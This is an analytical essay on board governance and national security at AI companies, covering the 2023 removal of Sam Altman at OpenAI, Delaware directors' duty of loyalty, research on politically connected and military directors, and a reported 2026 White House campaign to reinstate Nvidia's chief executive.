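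Will Hurd, a former CIA officer, left OpenAI's board at least four months before the vote to remove Altman. The Hill's *Hurd says he was ‘freaked out’ by briefing while on OpenAI board* puts his resignation in June 2023, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Loses Director With Exit of Republican Hopeful Hurd* (2023) reported it on 13 July.

Hurd's departure may still have mattered to Sutskever's calculation. Two other directors, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's company Neuralink, had left in March. Sutskever testified that a run of quick departures had changed the balance of the board, though he could not recall who had gone. If all three had stayed, the board would have had nine directors, and four votes would not have been enough. If Hurd alone had stayed, four votes out of seven would have been enough, so the firing did not depend on the former CIA officer's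 departure.

Hurd is also a useful comparison because he is a documented case of a security figure at OpenAI being frightened by a model. After the crisis, he wrote that he had been "freaked out" by a board briefing on the system that became GPT-4. He had spent two decades in national security, and wrote that this had happened to him only once before. He argued that the governance of such technology "can't be left to the whims of a few people" and that developers of powerful models should need a federal permit to release them. He made this call for more government control in a magazine, under his own name. In OpenAI's *Will Hurd joins*, Altman had welcomed him to the board for understanding both AI and public policy.

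### Distrust of Altman or alarm about a model

News reports that week described a warning similar to the "alarm bells" in the LessWrong post. *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough* (Hetzner, 2023) relays a Reuters report, citing two sources, that OpenAI researchers had warned the board about a possible breakthrough on a project called Q*, which they thought could threaten humanity. If the warning reached the directors, it came from the company's own staff, so it would not be evidence that an agency was involved. It might help explain why the directors acted in November and not in the spring.

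It cannot explain the distrust, which began earlier. On 30 September 2022, before ChatGPT was released, Murati wrote a document complaining that Altman's "constant panic" caused chaos and that he kept moving people and projects around. She testified that her concerns were "completely management related". She also said that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

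The law firm WilmerHale reached a similar view after reviewing the firing for a special committee of OpenAI's new board. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board, and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published, the directors fired Altman because trust between them and him had broken down, not because of concerns about "product safety or security", the pace of model development, or OpenAI's finances. The firm also concluded that the board had acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct had not required it to remove him.

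The review's summary is good evidence that a scare over GPT-5 or Q* did not cause the firing, since that would have been a concern about safety or pace. It is weaker evidence against a national security motive, because "product safety or security" most naturally refers to OpenAI's products and the summary does not mention governments. Only the summary is public, and OpenAI, which paid for the review, had an interest in settling the matter.

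The finding is easier to believe because the directors who lost their seats say much the same, and they had no reason to protect the new leadership. McCauley testified about resistance to oversight, lies, and concerns raised by senior executives. Piedmont Exedra's report from the trial quotes her as saying that she and her colleagues had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Toner described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board, with no single cause. Fortune (2023) reported that she had told the *Wall Street Journal* in December 2023, well before she was questioned under oath, that the aim was to strengthen OpenAI and help it achieve its mission.

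Altman disputes all this. He told the court that he was honest and trustworthy and had not been trying to deceive the board, according to California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk*. Sutskever's memo also had faults. He admitted that he had relied on Murati for several of its stories without checking them with the people involved, and said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". The directors may have judged Altman unfairly, but their motive depends more on what they believed than on whether they were right.

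The strongest point in favour of the weak version is a text message in which Murati told Altman during the crisis that the directors did not care if everyone quit and just did not want his "hand on agi". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) The quarrel over candour was also partly about safety. Field's list of what the directors thought Altman had lied about or left out includes OpenAI's safety processes, and part of Sutskever's memo concerned whether a new model needed an internal safety review.

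The directors worried about who would control a very powerful technology, but that was their job, because the nonprofit's purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits humanity. Sutskever and D'Angelo signed the same document as Toner and McCauley. The LessWrong post also noted that Toner and McCauley had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people fear that advanced AI could be catastrophic. A director with that fear would have reason to distrust a chief executive they thought was lying to them, even without a degree in security studies.

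Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that the directors had learned about ChatGPT on Twitter, as Hetzner (2024) reported in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. This counts against the idea that the state was watching OpenAI through its board, since the directors would have been a poor source of information.

### What the directors did after the vote

A plan to bring OpenAI under government supervision would have needed a chief executive willing to go along with it. The directors first chose Murati, who almost immediately began working for Altman's return, and then Shear, whom Murati described to Altman as a "rando twitch guy". Toner described Murati as "remarkably passive" in the days after the firing and totally uninterested in telling her staff that she had contributed to the decision.

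WilmerHale found that the board had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning important partners, and had not expected the firing to destabilise the company. Sutskever called the process rushed and put this down to the directors' inexperience. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. This doesn't rule out a government plan, which could also have been poorly prepared, but it looks much more like the work of four people who had thought hard about whether to fire Altman and very little about what would happen afterwards.

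That weekend the directors considered a merger with Anthropic that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever did not know which side made the first approach, but he remembered a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei. He remembered Toner as the director who most supported the merger, though he was very unhappy about the idea himself. The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

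A merger would have put OpenAI under the control of a competing private company. That fits a wish for more cautious management, but not the prediction in the LessWrong post that supervision would pass to Microsoft, which supported Altman throughout. If security agencies wanted OpenAI tied more closely to Microsoft, Toner and McCauley were working against that goal, and the theory holds only if the two directors meant to lose.

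Sutskever also recalled a meeting at which executives warned the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that this would go against its mission. He remembered Toner replying that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. That would be a strange answer from someone trying to secure a strategic asset for the United States, because an agency that wanted to supervise the country's leading AI company would presumably want it to survive.

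### Contact with officials

None of these accounts reports that a director spoke to a government official about Altman before the vote. Such a conversation would be the decisive evidence for the strong version of the claim. The lack of any report of one is some evidence against that version, but how much depends on how hard anyone looked.

Nobody in Musk's lawsuit had much reason to look for national security ties. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's charitable purpose, and a judge dismissed his claims after an advisory jury sided with OpenAI, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported. The outside party he accused of helping to engineer the 2023 "coup" and seize the board was Microsoft. The people involved in the case could easily have missed a private phone call between a director and an old acquaintance in government.

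On the other hand, OpenAI would have benefited from showing that the people who fired Altman were acting for somebody else, and its lawyer explored the idea. She asked Sutskever about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, and about Holden Karnofsky, who had been associated with the same funder and is married to Daniela Amodei. The suspected party was Anthropic. On their own, these connections are no better as evidence than the ones in the LessWrong post, and Sutskever knew only vaguely about Toner's association with Open Philanthropy. But the merger talks with Anthropic did happen, although after the firing, and there is no comparable event involving a government.

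The strong version is therefore unlikely, though a secret contact remains possible. Anyone who believes it would have to explain why an agency's plan began with complaints from two executives, needed the votes of Sutskever and D'Angelo, and left no trace in testimony from people who had since fallen out with one another. The weak version cannot be settled in the same way. Someone who has spent years studying AI and security presumably uses that knowledge in every decision about an AI company, and no deposition could separate its influence from that of a more general fear of what AI might do. But a director can have security concerns without representing a government, and the known reasons for distrusting Altman were enough to produce the vote without those concerns.

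In May 2024, Toner and McCauley wrote in *The Economist* that they stood by the firing, that AI companies could not be trusted to govern themselves, and that governments must regulate them, Business Insider reported. Their call for regulation more likely reflects their experience of trying to restrain the company from inside, and losing their seats within a week of the firing, than a national security motive for removing Altman. OpenAI's clearest tie to the intelligence world, Paul Nakasone's appointment, came the following month, when Altman was again chief executive.

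## Whose interests would a director with national security ties serve?

Paul Nakasone spent his career working for the US government before joining OpenAI's board in June 2024, which gave him a legal duty to OpenAI. If he voted to dismiss Sam Altman and cited national security, the other directors would have to ask what he meant, because the phrase can refer to the country's safety but also to a president's policy, an agency's preferences, a company's sales goals or a director's job prospects.

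### What "national security" can stand for

Suppose an AI company finds that its newest model is extremely good at finding flaws in software. A director who cares about the country's safety over decades might want the people who maintain power grids and hospitals to get the model first. The administration in office might prefer a quick general release, to keep American products ahead of Chinese ones. An intelligence agency might want the model to itself, because it could use flaws that nobody else knows about to break into other countries' computers. The company's sales staff would like to sell the model to all of them. The director might also own shares in a cybersecurity firm whose business the model would ruin.

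A director could defend any of these positions by appealing to national security. The country's long-term safety is the most respectable of them and the hardest to define. Two retired generals can disagree about whether a careless American company or a faster foreign one is the greater danger, and therefore about whether the company needs a more cautious or a bolder chief executive.

Government policy is easier to identify, but it can change with an election, and a private citizen on a board must obey the law but has no general duty to advance that policy. Agencies also want different things. One that buys AI models wants few restrictions on their use, while one that tests them wants early access and enough time for testing. Sales to the government serve the company's own interest, so a director can pursue them openly. A director's personal interests include shares, consulting work and reputation.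 The hope of another government post is especially awkward, because colleagues can't see it and it gives the director a reason to please officials.

### Undivided loyalty

According to the State of Delaware, the duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith to advance the corporation's best interests and to refrain from harming it. In an ordinary business corporation, that means pursuing long-term value for stockholders. A director would have no lawful reason to vote to dismiss the chief executive if they thought it would make the United States safer but the company poorer.

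National security and a company's financial interests often align, since a company that loses its technology to foreign spies loses money too. Conflicts arise when a director also has obligations to another organisation. In *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983), two directors of UOP also worked for its majority owner, Signal. They used UOP's information to work out that Signal could profitably pay up to $24 a share for the rest of the company. They didn't tell UOP's other directors, and Signal paid $21. The Delaware Supreme Court held that someone who serves two companies owes each the whole duty of loyalty, with "no dilution".

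A serving official on a company's board has a similar problem, except that their other duty is to a government instead of Signal. When the two duties conflict, the official can't split their loyalty and has to stay out of the decision at the company, in the government, or both. A former official no longer owes the government this loyalty, apart from a lasting duty to keep secrets.

A director chosen by an investor is the closest commercial parallel to a director with a sponsor in government. *In re Trados Inc. Shareholder Litigation* (Laster, 2013), a ruling of Delaware's Court of Chancery, concerned the sale of a translation software company whose venture capital investors had named several directors. The buyer paid $60 million. The investors' preferred stock entitled them to the first $57.9 million, and a bonus plan rewarded managers for completing a sale. Managers received $7.8 million,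 the preferred stockholders $52.2 million and the common stockholders nothing.

Laster examined each director and found that six of the seven were not disinterested and independent. Three were partners in the investing firms and owed duties to them, and the sale suited those firms much better than the common stockholders. Two were managers who received large payments. The sixth, Joseph Prang, did not work for an investor but had long-standing business ties to Sequoia, the firm that had put him on the board. The directors therefore had to prove that the sale was entirely fair, and they succeeded because the common stock had been worth nothing before the sale.

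Prang's position is the closest to that of a retired general, who draws no salary from his old service but may still feel he owes it something. Even then, a tie to a sponsor creates a conflict only where the sponsor's interests differ from the company's, and a conflict is not in itself a breach of duty. Laster also rejected the theory that directors elected by one class of stock may favour that class. By the same reasoning, the directors elected by Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust owe their loyalty to the company, not the Trust.

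The Trados board had also dismissed a chief executive, Dev Ganesan, about a year before it agreed to the sale. He had missed his budgets and cash was running low, which would worry any stockholder. Around the same time, the directors decided to look for a buyer, as the investors wanted. A dismissal can therefore serve both the company and a sponsor, and an outsider would struggle to tell which of them a director meant to serve.

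A board's decision normally stands even if one director's vote was compromised. Courts presume that directors acted in good faith, and a challenger has to show that the board lacked a disinterested and independent majority. A general secretly acting for an agency would matter most if he cast the deciding vote or hid the arrangement from other directors who would have wanted to know about it.

### The 2025 changes to Delaware's conflict rules

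*An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, March 2025) rewrote the state's rules on transactions where directors have a conflict of interest. Suppose a company makes a deal with an organisation that one of its directors helps to run. If the disinterested directors know the material facts and approve the deal in good faith and without gross negligence, a court can no longer award damages against the conflicted director because of the conflict. Approval by disinterested stockholders, or proof that the deal was fair, has the same effect.

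Under the Act, a "familial, financial, professional, employment, or other" relationship disqualifies a director if it would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. A current job at the Pentagon would plainly count in a vote on a Pentagon contract, and a strong sense of obligation to former colleagues might. Being chosen by an interested party is not, by itself, evidence of a conflict.

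If a listed company's board finds that a director meets the stock exchange's test of independence, courts presume that the director is disinterested in any transaction to which the director is not a party. A challenger then needs "substantial and particularized facts" to show otherwise. *Ayers v. Foley* was the first decision to interpret this part of Delaware's corporation law. Bouchard, Darby and colleagues concluded in *Delaware’s First Read on the DGCL Section 144 Safe Harbor* that such challenges are now materially harder to get past the opening stage of a lawsuit.

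The exchange's test does not cover ties to a government, so a former general can pass it and then be presumed disinterested in a vote about his former branch of the military. Anthropic's directors can benefit from the same presumption once the company's shares trade on Nasdaq, where it applied to list them.

The Act matters more for contracts than for dismissals, because a dismissal is not a deal with a director's other employer. A stockholder who believed a director had voted out the chief executive on an agency's behalf would bring an ordinary claim for breach of the duty of loyalty. Such claims remain available after *Rutledge v. Clearway*, which upheld the Act, according to WilmerHale's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026). The Act also does not bar suits against outsiders who knowingly help a director breach a duty,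 though a federal agency could probably plead sovereign immunity.

Proof would be the larger obstacle. Under the same Act, stockholders with a proper purpose can inspect board minutes, the papers directors received and the questionnaires directors fill in about their independence. They can obtain other records, such as private messages, only in narrow circumstances. A director's phone call to an old colleague would probably not appear in any of these records.

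### The duty to watch, and the wider duty to the public

A director's duty of loyalty includes monitoring the company's compliance with the law. Since the 1996 *Caremark* decision, Delaware courts have expected directors to make a good-faith effort to monitor the main legal risks and respond to warning signs. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a lawsuit to proceed against directors of an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board apparently had no system for monitoring food safety.

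Gold's *The New Concept of Loyalty in Corporate Law* (2009) describes an unusual result of this line of cases: a director with no conflict can be disloyal even while sincerely trying to benefit the company. Breaking the law to increase the company's profits is the clearest example. If a chief executive ignores export rules or the security terms of a government contract, every director has a duty to respond, whether a former general or a former banker.

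This duty is weaker where no law is at stake. After Russian hackers broke into the software company SolarWinds and used that access to enter its customers' networks, stockholders sued the directors for poor oversight of cybersecurity. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed the case, partly because the stockholders had not shown that the company had broken the law. Directors may remove a chief executive for bad security, but a court is unlikely to punish them for failing to do so.

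Directors of a public benefit corporation weigh its public purpose as well as profit. Anthropic's stated public purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Its directors could therefore lawfully remove a chief executive for endangering the public, even if stockholders lost money as a result. The purpose would give less support to a director who wanted to favour American power at other countries' expense, because it refers to humanity.

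Delaware law protects such a balancing decision if it is informed and disinterested and some sensible person could approve it. Only stockholders can sue over the balance, and they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Anthropic has acknowledged that this form of company does not make directors directly accountable to other stakeholders. This wide discretion is useful to an honest director, but it can also help a director publicly justify a decision made to favour a sponsor.

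### Four invented cases

Suppose hired testers copy an AI company's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it. The chief executive has twice refused to pay for better protection. A retired general on the board can lawfully argue for dismissing the chief executive, because thieves could take the company's most valuable asset and customers could sue. In a public benefit corporation, she can also cite the harm that thieves might do with the model.

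Suppose the director's old agency also wants a new chief executive who would let it install monitoring equipment on the company's network. She can't support a change for that reason unless she honestly thinks the equipment would be good for the company. Agreeing with the agency about the risk doesn't by itself require her to stay out of the vote. But she should tell the board and recuse herself if she has promised to help the agency, or if she owns part of a security firm that the chief executive has refused to hire.

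Suspected foreign ties raise a problem of evidence. For example, a friend in government might tell a former intelligence officer on the board that the chief executive has hidden business dealings with a foreign state. If this is true, the board has strong grounds for dismissal, because the chief executive has concealed a conflict of interest and the company could lose licences and customers. But the board must base the dismissal on conduct. Dismissing someone because of where their family comes from would ordinarily be illegal discrimination, and a director may not make the company break the law.

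The agency may want the chief executive gone but not intend to produce evidence. In that case, the director shouldn't present the agency's wish as his own judgement. He should reveal where the allegation came from, as far as secrecy law lets him, and ask the board to hire investigators. He can still vote on what they find. If he were a serving official whose agency was investigating the chief executive, he would have to take no part in the matter from the start, because his employer would have a stake in the outcome and he would know things he could not tell the other directors.

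The chief executive of another company might turn down a $500 million military contract because the defence department won't accept limits on how it uses the model. (Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began in a similar way.) A director may lawfully object to the lost revenue. In a public benefit corporation, directors could reasonably support or oppose the refusal, since some would think the public is safer if the armed forces have the model and others would think it is safer if they don't. But a director who argues only that the armed forces need the model is giving the armed forces' reason, and would still have to connect it to the company's value or its public purpose.

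The director should recuse themselves if they work for the department, consult for it, are discussing a job there, or own shares in another contractor that would profit from the deal. Recusal would not remove the department's influence, though. If officials threaten to punish the company for refusing, every director has a lawful reason to consider replacing the chief executive. A board perfectly loyal to the company might then do what the department wants because refusing would harm the company too much.

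Finally, suppose a chief executive orders the release of a model although internal tests show that it gives real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Every director has lawful reasons to object, including the risk of lawsuits and deaths, though OpenAI's directors could judge the release only by the company's mission. A director serving a sponsor would object because an agency wanted to keep the model off the market and have sole use of it. A serving official who had tested the model for the government should not take part in the decision, and neither should a director with money in a competitor.

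The board could stop this release without dismissing anyone. To go further, it would want another reason, such as the chief executive having hidden the test results. A director who pushed straight for dismissal when a delay would remove the danger should expect colleagues to ask why.

### What former officials do for a company's contracts and share price

Economists have studied thousands of directors with political or military backgrounds, mostly to see what companies gain from them. One reason companies appoint such directors is to protect themselves against political risk. *Countering Political Risk With Board Appointments* (2025) found that a one-standard-deviation rise in a company's political risk made it 7.7% more likely to appoint a politically connected director. Companies facing political uncertainty preferred people with federal government experience to those with state or local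 experience.

Politically connected companies also win more government work. *Politically Connected Boards of Directors and The Allocation of Procurement Contracts* (Goldman, Rocholl and So, 2013) examines the 1994 election, when both houses of Congress changed hands. Companies whose boards had ties to the winning party gained a large amount of contract business, while those with ties to the losing party lost business. *Political Connections and Government Contracting* (2024) reports that connected companies around the world are more likely to receive contracts and receive larger ones.

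The study closest to national security, Ağca and Igan's *The Lion's Share* (2015), uses the rise in defence spending after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which no company could have planned for. It compares contracts in the fiscal year before the attacks with contracts two years later. Defence contracts nearly doubled in size for companies with board ties to the armed forces but grew by less than 10% for companies without them. Ağca and Igan found no similar effect in contracts from civilian agencies, whose budgets the attacks should not have affected.

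However, fewer than 1% of the defence contractors in the sample had such a board tie, and a company counted as connected even if its director had only sat on another board with someone from the armed forces. A later version of *The Lions Share* gives a smaller estimate: companies that lobbied received about a third more than those that didn't, and the evidence for board ties was similar. The gains went mainly to companies with limited ability to help the Pentagon efficiently, and appeared when contracts received less scrutiny.

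These results show that a director's connections can be worth money to a company. While contracts are coming in, the company, its chief executive and its allies in government all want the same thing, so the research can't show whose side a director would take if the chief executive turned one down. It suggests that a company dependent on government sales has a stronger business reason to replace a chief executive whom officials dislike.

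Share prices are even less direct evidence. *Do Outside Directors with Government Experience Create Value?* (Kang and Zhang, 2018) studied 20,101 appointments of outside directors at American companies from 1990 to 2007. When a company appointed a former official, its shares did 0.56% worse than expected over three days. The loss largely disappeared at companies that sold a lot to the government or worked in regulated industries. Lockheed Martin, which makes fighter jets, had five former officials among its 13 outside directors in 2006, including an admiral who had led US Strategic Command.

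On the other hand, *Political Connections and Firm Value*, by Do, Lee and Nguyen, found that companies whose directors had social ties to a newly elected governor gained 3.89% in value. The study compared winners and losers of very close elections, which luck largely decides. Together the two studies suggest that investors value access to people currently in power, not a government career as such. In both cases investors were guessing at future profits, which tells us almost nothing about a director's loyalty.

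Kang and Zhang found that former officials were more likely than other outside directors to miss board meetings, especially if they sat on several boards or had social ties to the chief executive. This supports the view that some companies appoint former officials because the chief executive finds them agreeable.

### What is known about dismissals

A few studies measure whether boards with veterans dismiss chief executives more readily. Pavićević and Keil (2025), in *The role of military directors in holding the CEO accountable*, argue that military service teaches people to hold a leader responsible for results. According to *Research* (2025), their article for managers, they examined 865 listed American manufacturers between 2010 and 2020. About a quarter of the boards had at least one veteran.

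Kanebridge News' *CEOs Face More Accountability When a Board Member Has Military Experience* reports that about 2.1% of companies whose return on assets was far below their industry's average dismissed the chief executive. The figure was 2.9% with one military director, 3.9% with two and 5.2% with three. The relative increase is large, but one veteran on the board means fewer than one extra dismissal for every hundred struggling companies.

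The effect was stronger when the veteran sat on the nominating committee, according to the Strategic Management Society's *Looking to Improve CEO Accountability*. It disappeared when the chief executive also chaired the board, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta. Altman and Dario Amodei do not chair their boards, though Amodei's sister chairs Anthropic's.

Cai, Hasan and colleagues (2021) also found in *Military Directors, Governance and Firm Behavior* that companies with independent military directors were more likely to force out a chief executive over poor performance and had less excessive pay. But *Military veterans on the board and executive compensation* found that boards with a larger share of veterans tend to pay the chief executive more, and that powerful chief executives are more likely to appoint veterans. Li and Rainville found in *Do Military Independent Directors Improve Firm Performance?*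 that companies with independent military directors tended to do worse and spend less on research. Troubled companies may seek out veterans, in which case the trouble may explain some of the extra dismissals.

Most of these veterans are not much like Nakasone either. KPMG (2020) found retired generals or admirals on the boards of only 7.2% of America's 500 largest listed companies, so most of the "military directors" in the dismissal studies probably served for some years and then had business careers. They may think like generals, but they have fewer friends at the top of an agency. The dismissals in the studies also followed poor profits, which are a bad measure of an AI laboratory that spends heavily on training new models. None of this research tests whether a director helped dismiss anyone to serve a government's interests.

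Who chose a director may matter more than the director's earlier career. In *Co-opted Boards*, Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014) measured the share of directors who had joined after the chief executive took office. The higher that share, the less likely the chief executive was to lose the job for poor performance. Nakasone joined OpenAI's board under Altman, so by this measure his presence is a reason to expect the board to be more lenient with Altman. Liddell joined Anthropic's board under Amodei, but the measure suits his case less well because it depends on chief executives influencing the choice of directors, and the Trust almost certainly chose him.

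Directors also have their own reputations to protect. Von Meyerinck, Romer and Schmid (2023) found that outside directors linked to a forced CEO departure lost votes in later re-elections if the departure stemmed from the board's failures. A retired general who sits on several boards might consider that risk before voting to dismiss a CEO.

Political ties can protect a chief executive too. *Are Political Connections a Blessing or a Curse?* (You and Du, 2012) found that in listed Chinese companies between 2005 and 2008, chief executives with political connections were less likely to lose their jobs, and that poor results put them at less risk than other chief executives. Those were the executives' own connections, in a country where the state has far more control over business, so the result applies only loosely to a former official on an American board.

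In November 2023, most of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless Altman came back. They also demanded two new lead independent directors, and *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) reports that they asked for Bret Taylor and Will Hurd, a former CIA officer.

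## Can a government sway the choice of chief executive without a board seat?

OpenAI's staff and investors got Altman back without help from any government. In November 2026 the board of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that train advanced AI models, also took back its chief executive within days of his departure, but this time US President Donald Trump had lobbied the directors. Trump had no seat or nominee on the board and no legal right to choose who ran the company.

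### From the resignation to the chair's refusal

*Too big to fail* (Curi, Caputo and Isenstadt, 2026) reports that earlier that year Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, had sent senior officials a memo of intelligence findings about Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive. The findings covered his relationship with Alice Huang, an executive at the Singapore-based company Megaspeed. Political Wire's *Trump Directed Effort to Reinstate Nvidia Chief* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that American security agencies believed she was a Chinese intelligence asset and might have helped smuggle Nvidia chips into China. Beijing denies that she was a spy. Jensen Huang acknowledges the relationship but disputes that she is a Chinese asset.

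In August 2025, President Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his ties to Chinese companies. Tan met Trump at the White House days later, and Trump then praised him. Later that month, Intel announced that the government would take a stake of about 10% in the company, without a board seat. Tan kept his job. The case shows that a government can put public pressure on a chief executive without a board seat, but not that it can force a change.

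Huang's allies began lobbying for his return within hours, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *How Trump, Vance and a war room brought Jensen Huang back* (Stanciuc, 2026). The allies included Uber founder Travis Kalanick, Goldman Sachs executive John Underwood, and technology investors Gavin Baker and Brad Gerstner.

Mollman recounts in *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* that on 16 November Trump told reporters he did not know whether Alice Huang was a spy and "would not mind" seeing Jensen Huang reinstated. The next day, Nvidia's chair, Harvey Jones, opened the company's quarterly earnings call by saying that the board did not intend to bring Jensen Huang back.

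Some of Trump's own cabinet agreed with the board. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, called for a "dramatic shakeup" and a new chief executive from outside the company.

Nvidia's shares fell sharply that week and pulled down other technology stocks. *Donald Trump Joined an Nvidia Board Meeting and Chastised Them* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that by Friday 20 November the Nasdaq had lost all its gains for the year. At a White House briefing that day, Trump said he wanted Huang to "make a big apology and go back". Paul Graham, who co-founded the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote that everyone in technology except the board thought the board had made a huge mistake.

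### The weekend of 21 and 22 November

Just after returning from a summit in China, Trump asked his vice president, JD Vance, to speak to Huang and work with Nvidia's directors. One of Huang's allies arranged a 45-minute call between Vance and Huang, but nobody brought Kress into the talks, although she was running the company.

Stanciuc, citing the New York Times, reports that Vance set out to get the board an assurance that the administration did not regard Huang as a national security threat and a statement that he was not facing criminal charges. Trump said he had first checked with Todd Blanche, the attorney general, and Jay Clayton, the head of intelligence, because he did not want to recommend Huang and then see someone indicted.

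Over the next 48 hours, Trump, Vance and other officials passed Blanche's assurances on to individual directors, according to a Wall Street Journal account quoted in Political Wire's *The Frantic White House Push to Get Jensen Huang Back* (2026). Madhani and Rugaber's *Why Donald Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back* (2026) names Bessent, who had changed sides within days, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick among the officials who helped persuade the board.

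On Sunday Trump wrote on his social network that reinstating Huang would be best for Nvidia and the country, and the board met that night.

Accounts differ on whether Trump joined the meeting. The news site Semafor, citing one unnamed source, reported that he had phoned in to argue for Huang. Curi and colleagues wrote that Trump had told CNBC he called in. But Gioino (2026), in *'Totally involved'*, wrote that Trump did not tell CNBC whether he had called in, only that he was "represented" there. In the same interview, Trump said he had been speaking to the board "directly and indirectly", according to the transcript in *Donald Trump Claims Credit for Jensen Huang Returning as Nvidia CEO* (2026). He probably did make the call, but it matters less because he had certainly put his case to the directors by then, in public and through Vance.

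### Monday's announcement

On 23 November Nvidia announced that all ten directors had voted to reinstate Huang as president, chief executive and a director, effective immediately. The company said they did so because several discussions with Huang had satisfied them of his candour and ability to lead, and because "input from senior levels of the United States government" had made them confident that his return posed no national security risk.

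The announcement did not identify the officials or describe what they had said. The board had already set up a committee of independent directors to investigate reports that a foreign intelligence service had targeted Huang, and Nvidia said the committee would continue its work. The directors therefore judged the risk based on what the officials told them, before their own inquiry was finished.

Delighted investors pushed Nvidia's shares up by nearly 31% on Monday, according to *Nvidia's one-man board* (Basu, 2026). The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose by 4.7%, and Wall Street recovered more than half of the previous week's losses that day. Nvidia gave back some of its gain on Tuesday.

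### The president's part and the market's

Trump told CNBC that he had spoken to the directors and "convinced them", and that the board had "decided to do what we wanted them to do". He had reason to overstate his influence, especially on a day when share prices were soaring. But Nvidia's announcement confirms the most important part of his account, that the directors received the government's view and relied on it.

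Pressure from the White House and from the market grew in the same week, so the dates alone don't show how much each influenced the directors. But Trump said the fall in the share price had made the directors "a lot easier to convince" than they had been a week and a half earlier. If that is accurate, he had already tried around the time of the resignation and they had turned him down, so his wishes alone were not enough.

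By the time he succeeded, stockholders had lost a great deal of money and the administration was now offering specific assurances. The losses gave the directors a lawful reason to rehire Huang, but the directors could not learn from the market whether Chinese intelligence had any hold over him. If it did, Nvidia could later lose export licences, customers and perhaps the chief executive again. Only the government could say much about any such hold, and Trump said the directors had asked about it.

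*Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Dan Ives, a technology analyst who thought the board had no choice but to bring Huang back. On this view, the White House only sped up a decision that investors would have forced anyway. The OpenAI case shows that investors can force a reinstatement, and Nvidia's directors also faced a petition with thousands of signatures and a campaign by founders including Elon Musk. Some of these people had money at stake, because Nvidia invests in much of the AI industry and investors feared that this support would weaken without Huang.

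But if the fall in the share price had been enough to change the board's mind, the board would not have needed to ask for an assurance. Most likely, the market gave the directors the motive to reverse themselves and the government removed the main obstacle. The lobbying is probably also why they reversed themselves that weekend and not weeks later, after the board's investigation.

Monday's rise in Nvidia's shares doesn't settle the matter either, because investors learned at the same time that Huang was back and that the president would go to unusual lengths to protect the company. The president's protection is also worth money to Nvidia, whose sales to China depend on Washington.

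### What the officials wanted

Both sides in the administration cited national security. The agencies were concerned about Huang's relationship with a suspected spy, while Trump feared losing Huang to a Chinese company. "That would be a far bigger threat," he told CNBC. When the interviewer asked about Alice Huang's reported contact with an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, Trump replied that China speaks to everybody, including him.

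His allies had encouraged him to doubt the agencies. Curi and colleagues report that the allies described Huang as a victim of "deep staters", meaning officials who secretly work against the elected government. One senior official made the better argument that the intelligence had never established that Huang was compromised or had knowingly broken the law. Even if that is true, the risk could still be real, because an intelligence service may cultivate someone for years before asking for anything.

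Another motive was that Trump and Vance saw Huang as a champion of open models, which anyone can download and run, against the closed models of OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic had been warning the administration that Nvidia's chips power the Chinese open models that are catching up. Huang's return therefore strengthened one side of a policy dispute between American companies.

Trump also had a financial interest. At the end of 2025 he held Nvidia shares worth between $12.5 million and $58 million, and his latest disclosure shows purchases of up to $380,000 a few weeks before the scandal. The White House says that outside institutions run his portfolio through computer models that copy market indexes, and that neither he nor his family can influence the trades. The disclosures contain no evidence that he directed them, but the shares he already held let him gain from the rally without trading.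 Federal conflict-of-interest rules do not formally bind a president, though official ethics guidance says presidents should act as if they did. A company director with the same holding would at least have had to disclose it to the other directors.

### A board without security specialists

No Nvidia director appears to have come from the armed forces or an intelligence agency. Associated Press' *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO* (2026) describes a board of business people, some with long ties to the company and others with experience at firms such as Taco Bell, PepsiCo and Eli Lilly. On recent boards, the directors closest to having a state background had civilian experience. In 2025 the board included Ellen Ochoa, a former astronaut who had run NASA's Johnson Space Center, and John Dabiri, an engineer who had advised President Biden on science.

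Trump said he did not know the board members, except perhaps one, so he did not exert his influence through a friend from the security services. Nothing in the reporting suggests that any director acted for the government.

The directors seem to have felt that they lacked expertise. Shortly before Huang's return, they set up a National Security and Export Control Committee of independent directors only, and it began hiring lawyers with national security experience, who would hire specialist advisers. A former intelligence chief on the board could have explained how far to trust an assurance "with everything we know", and which agencies to ask about it. He might have made the board harder to persuade, or Vance might have called him first.

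### Criticism and the Senate hearing

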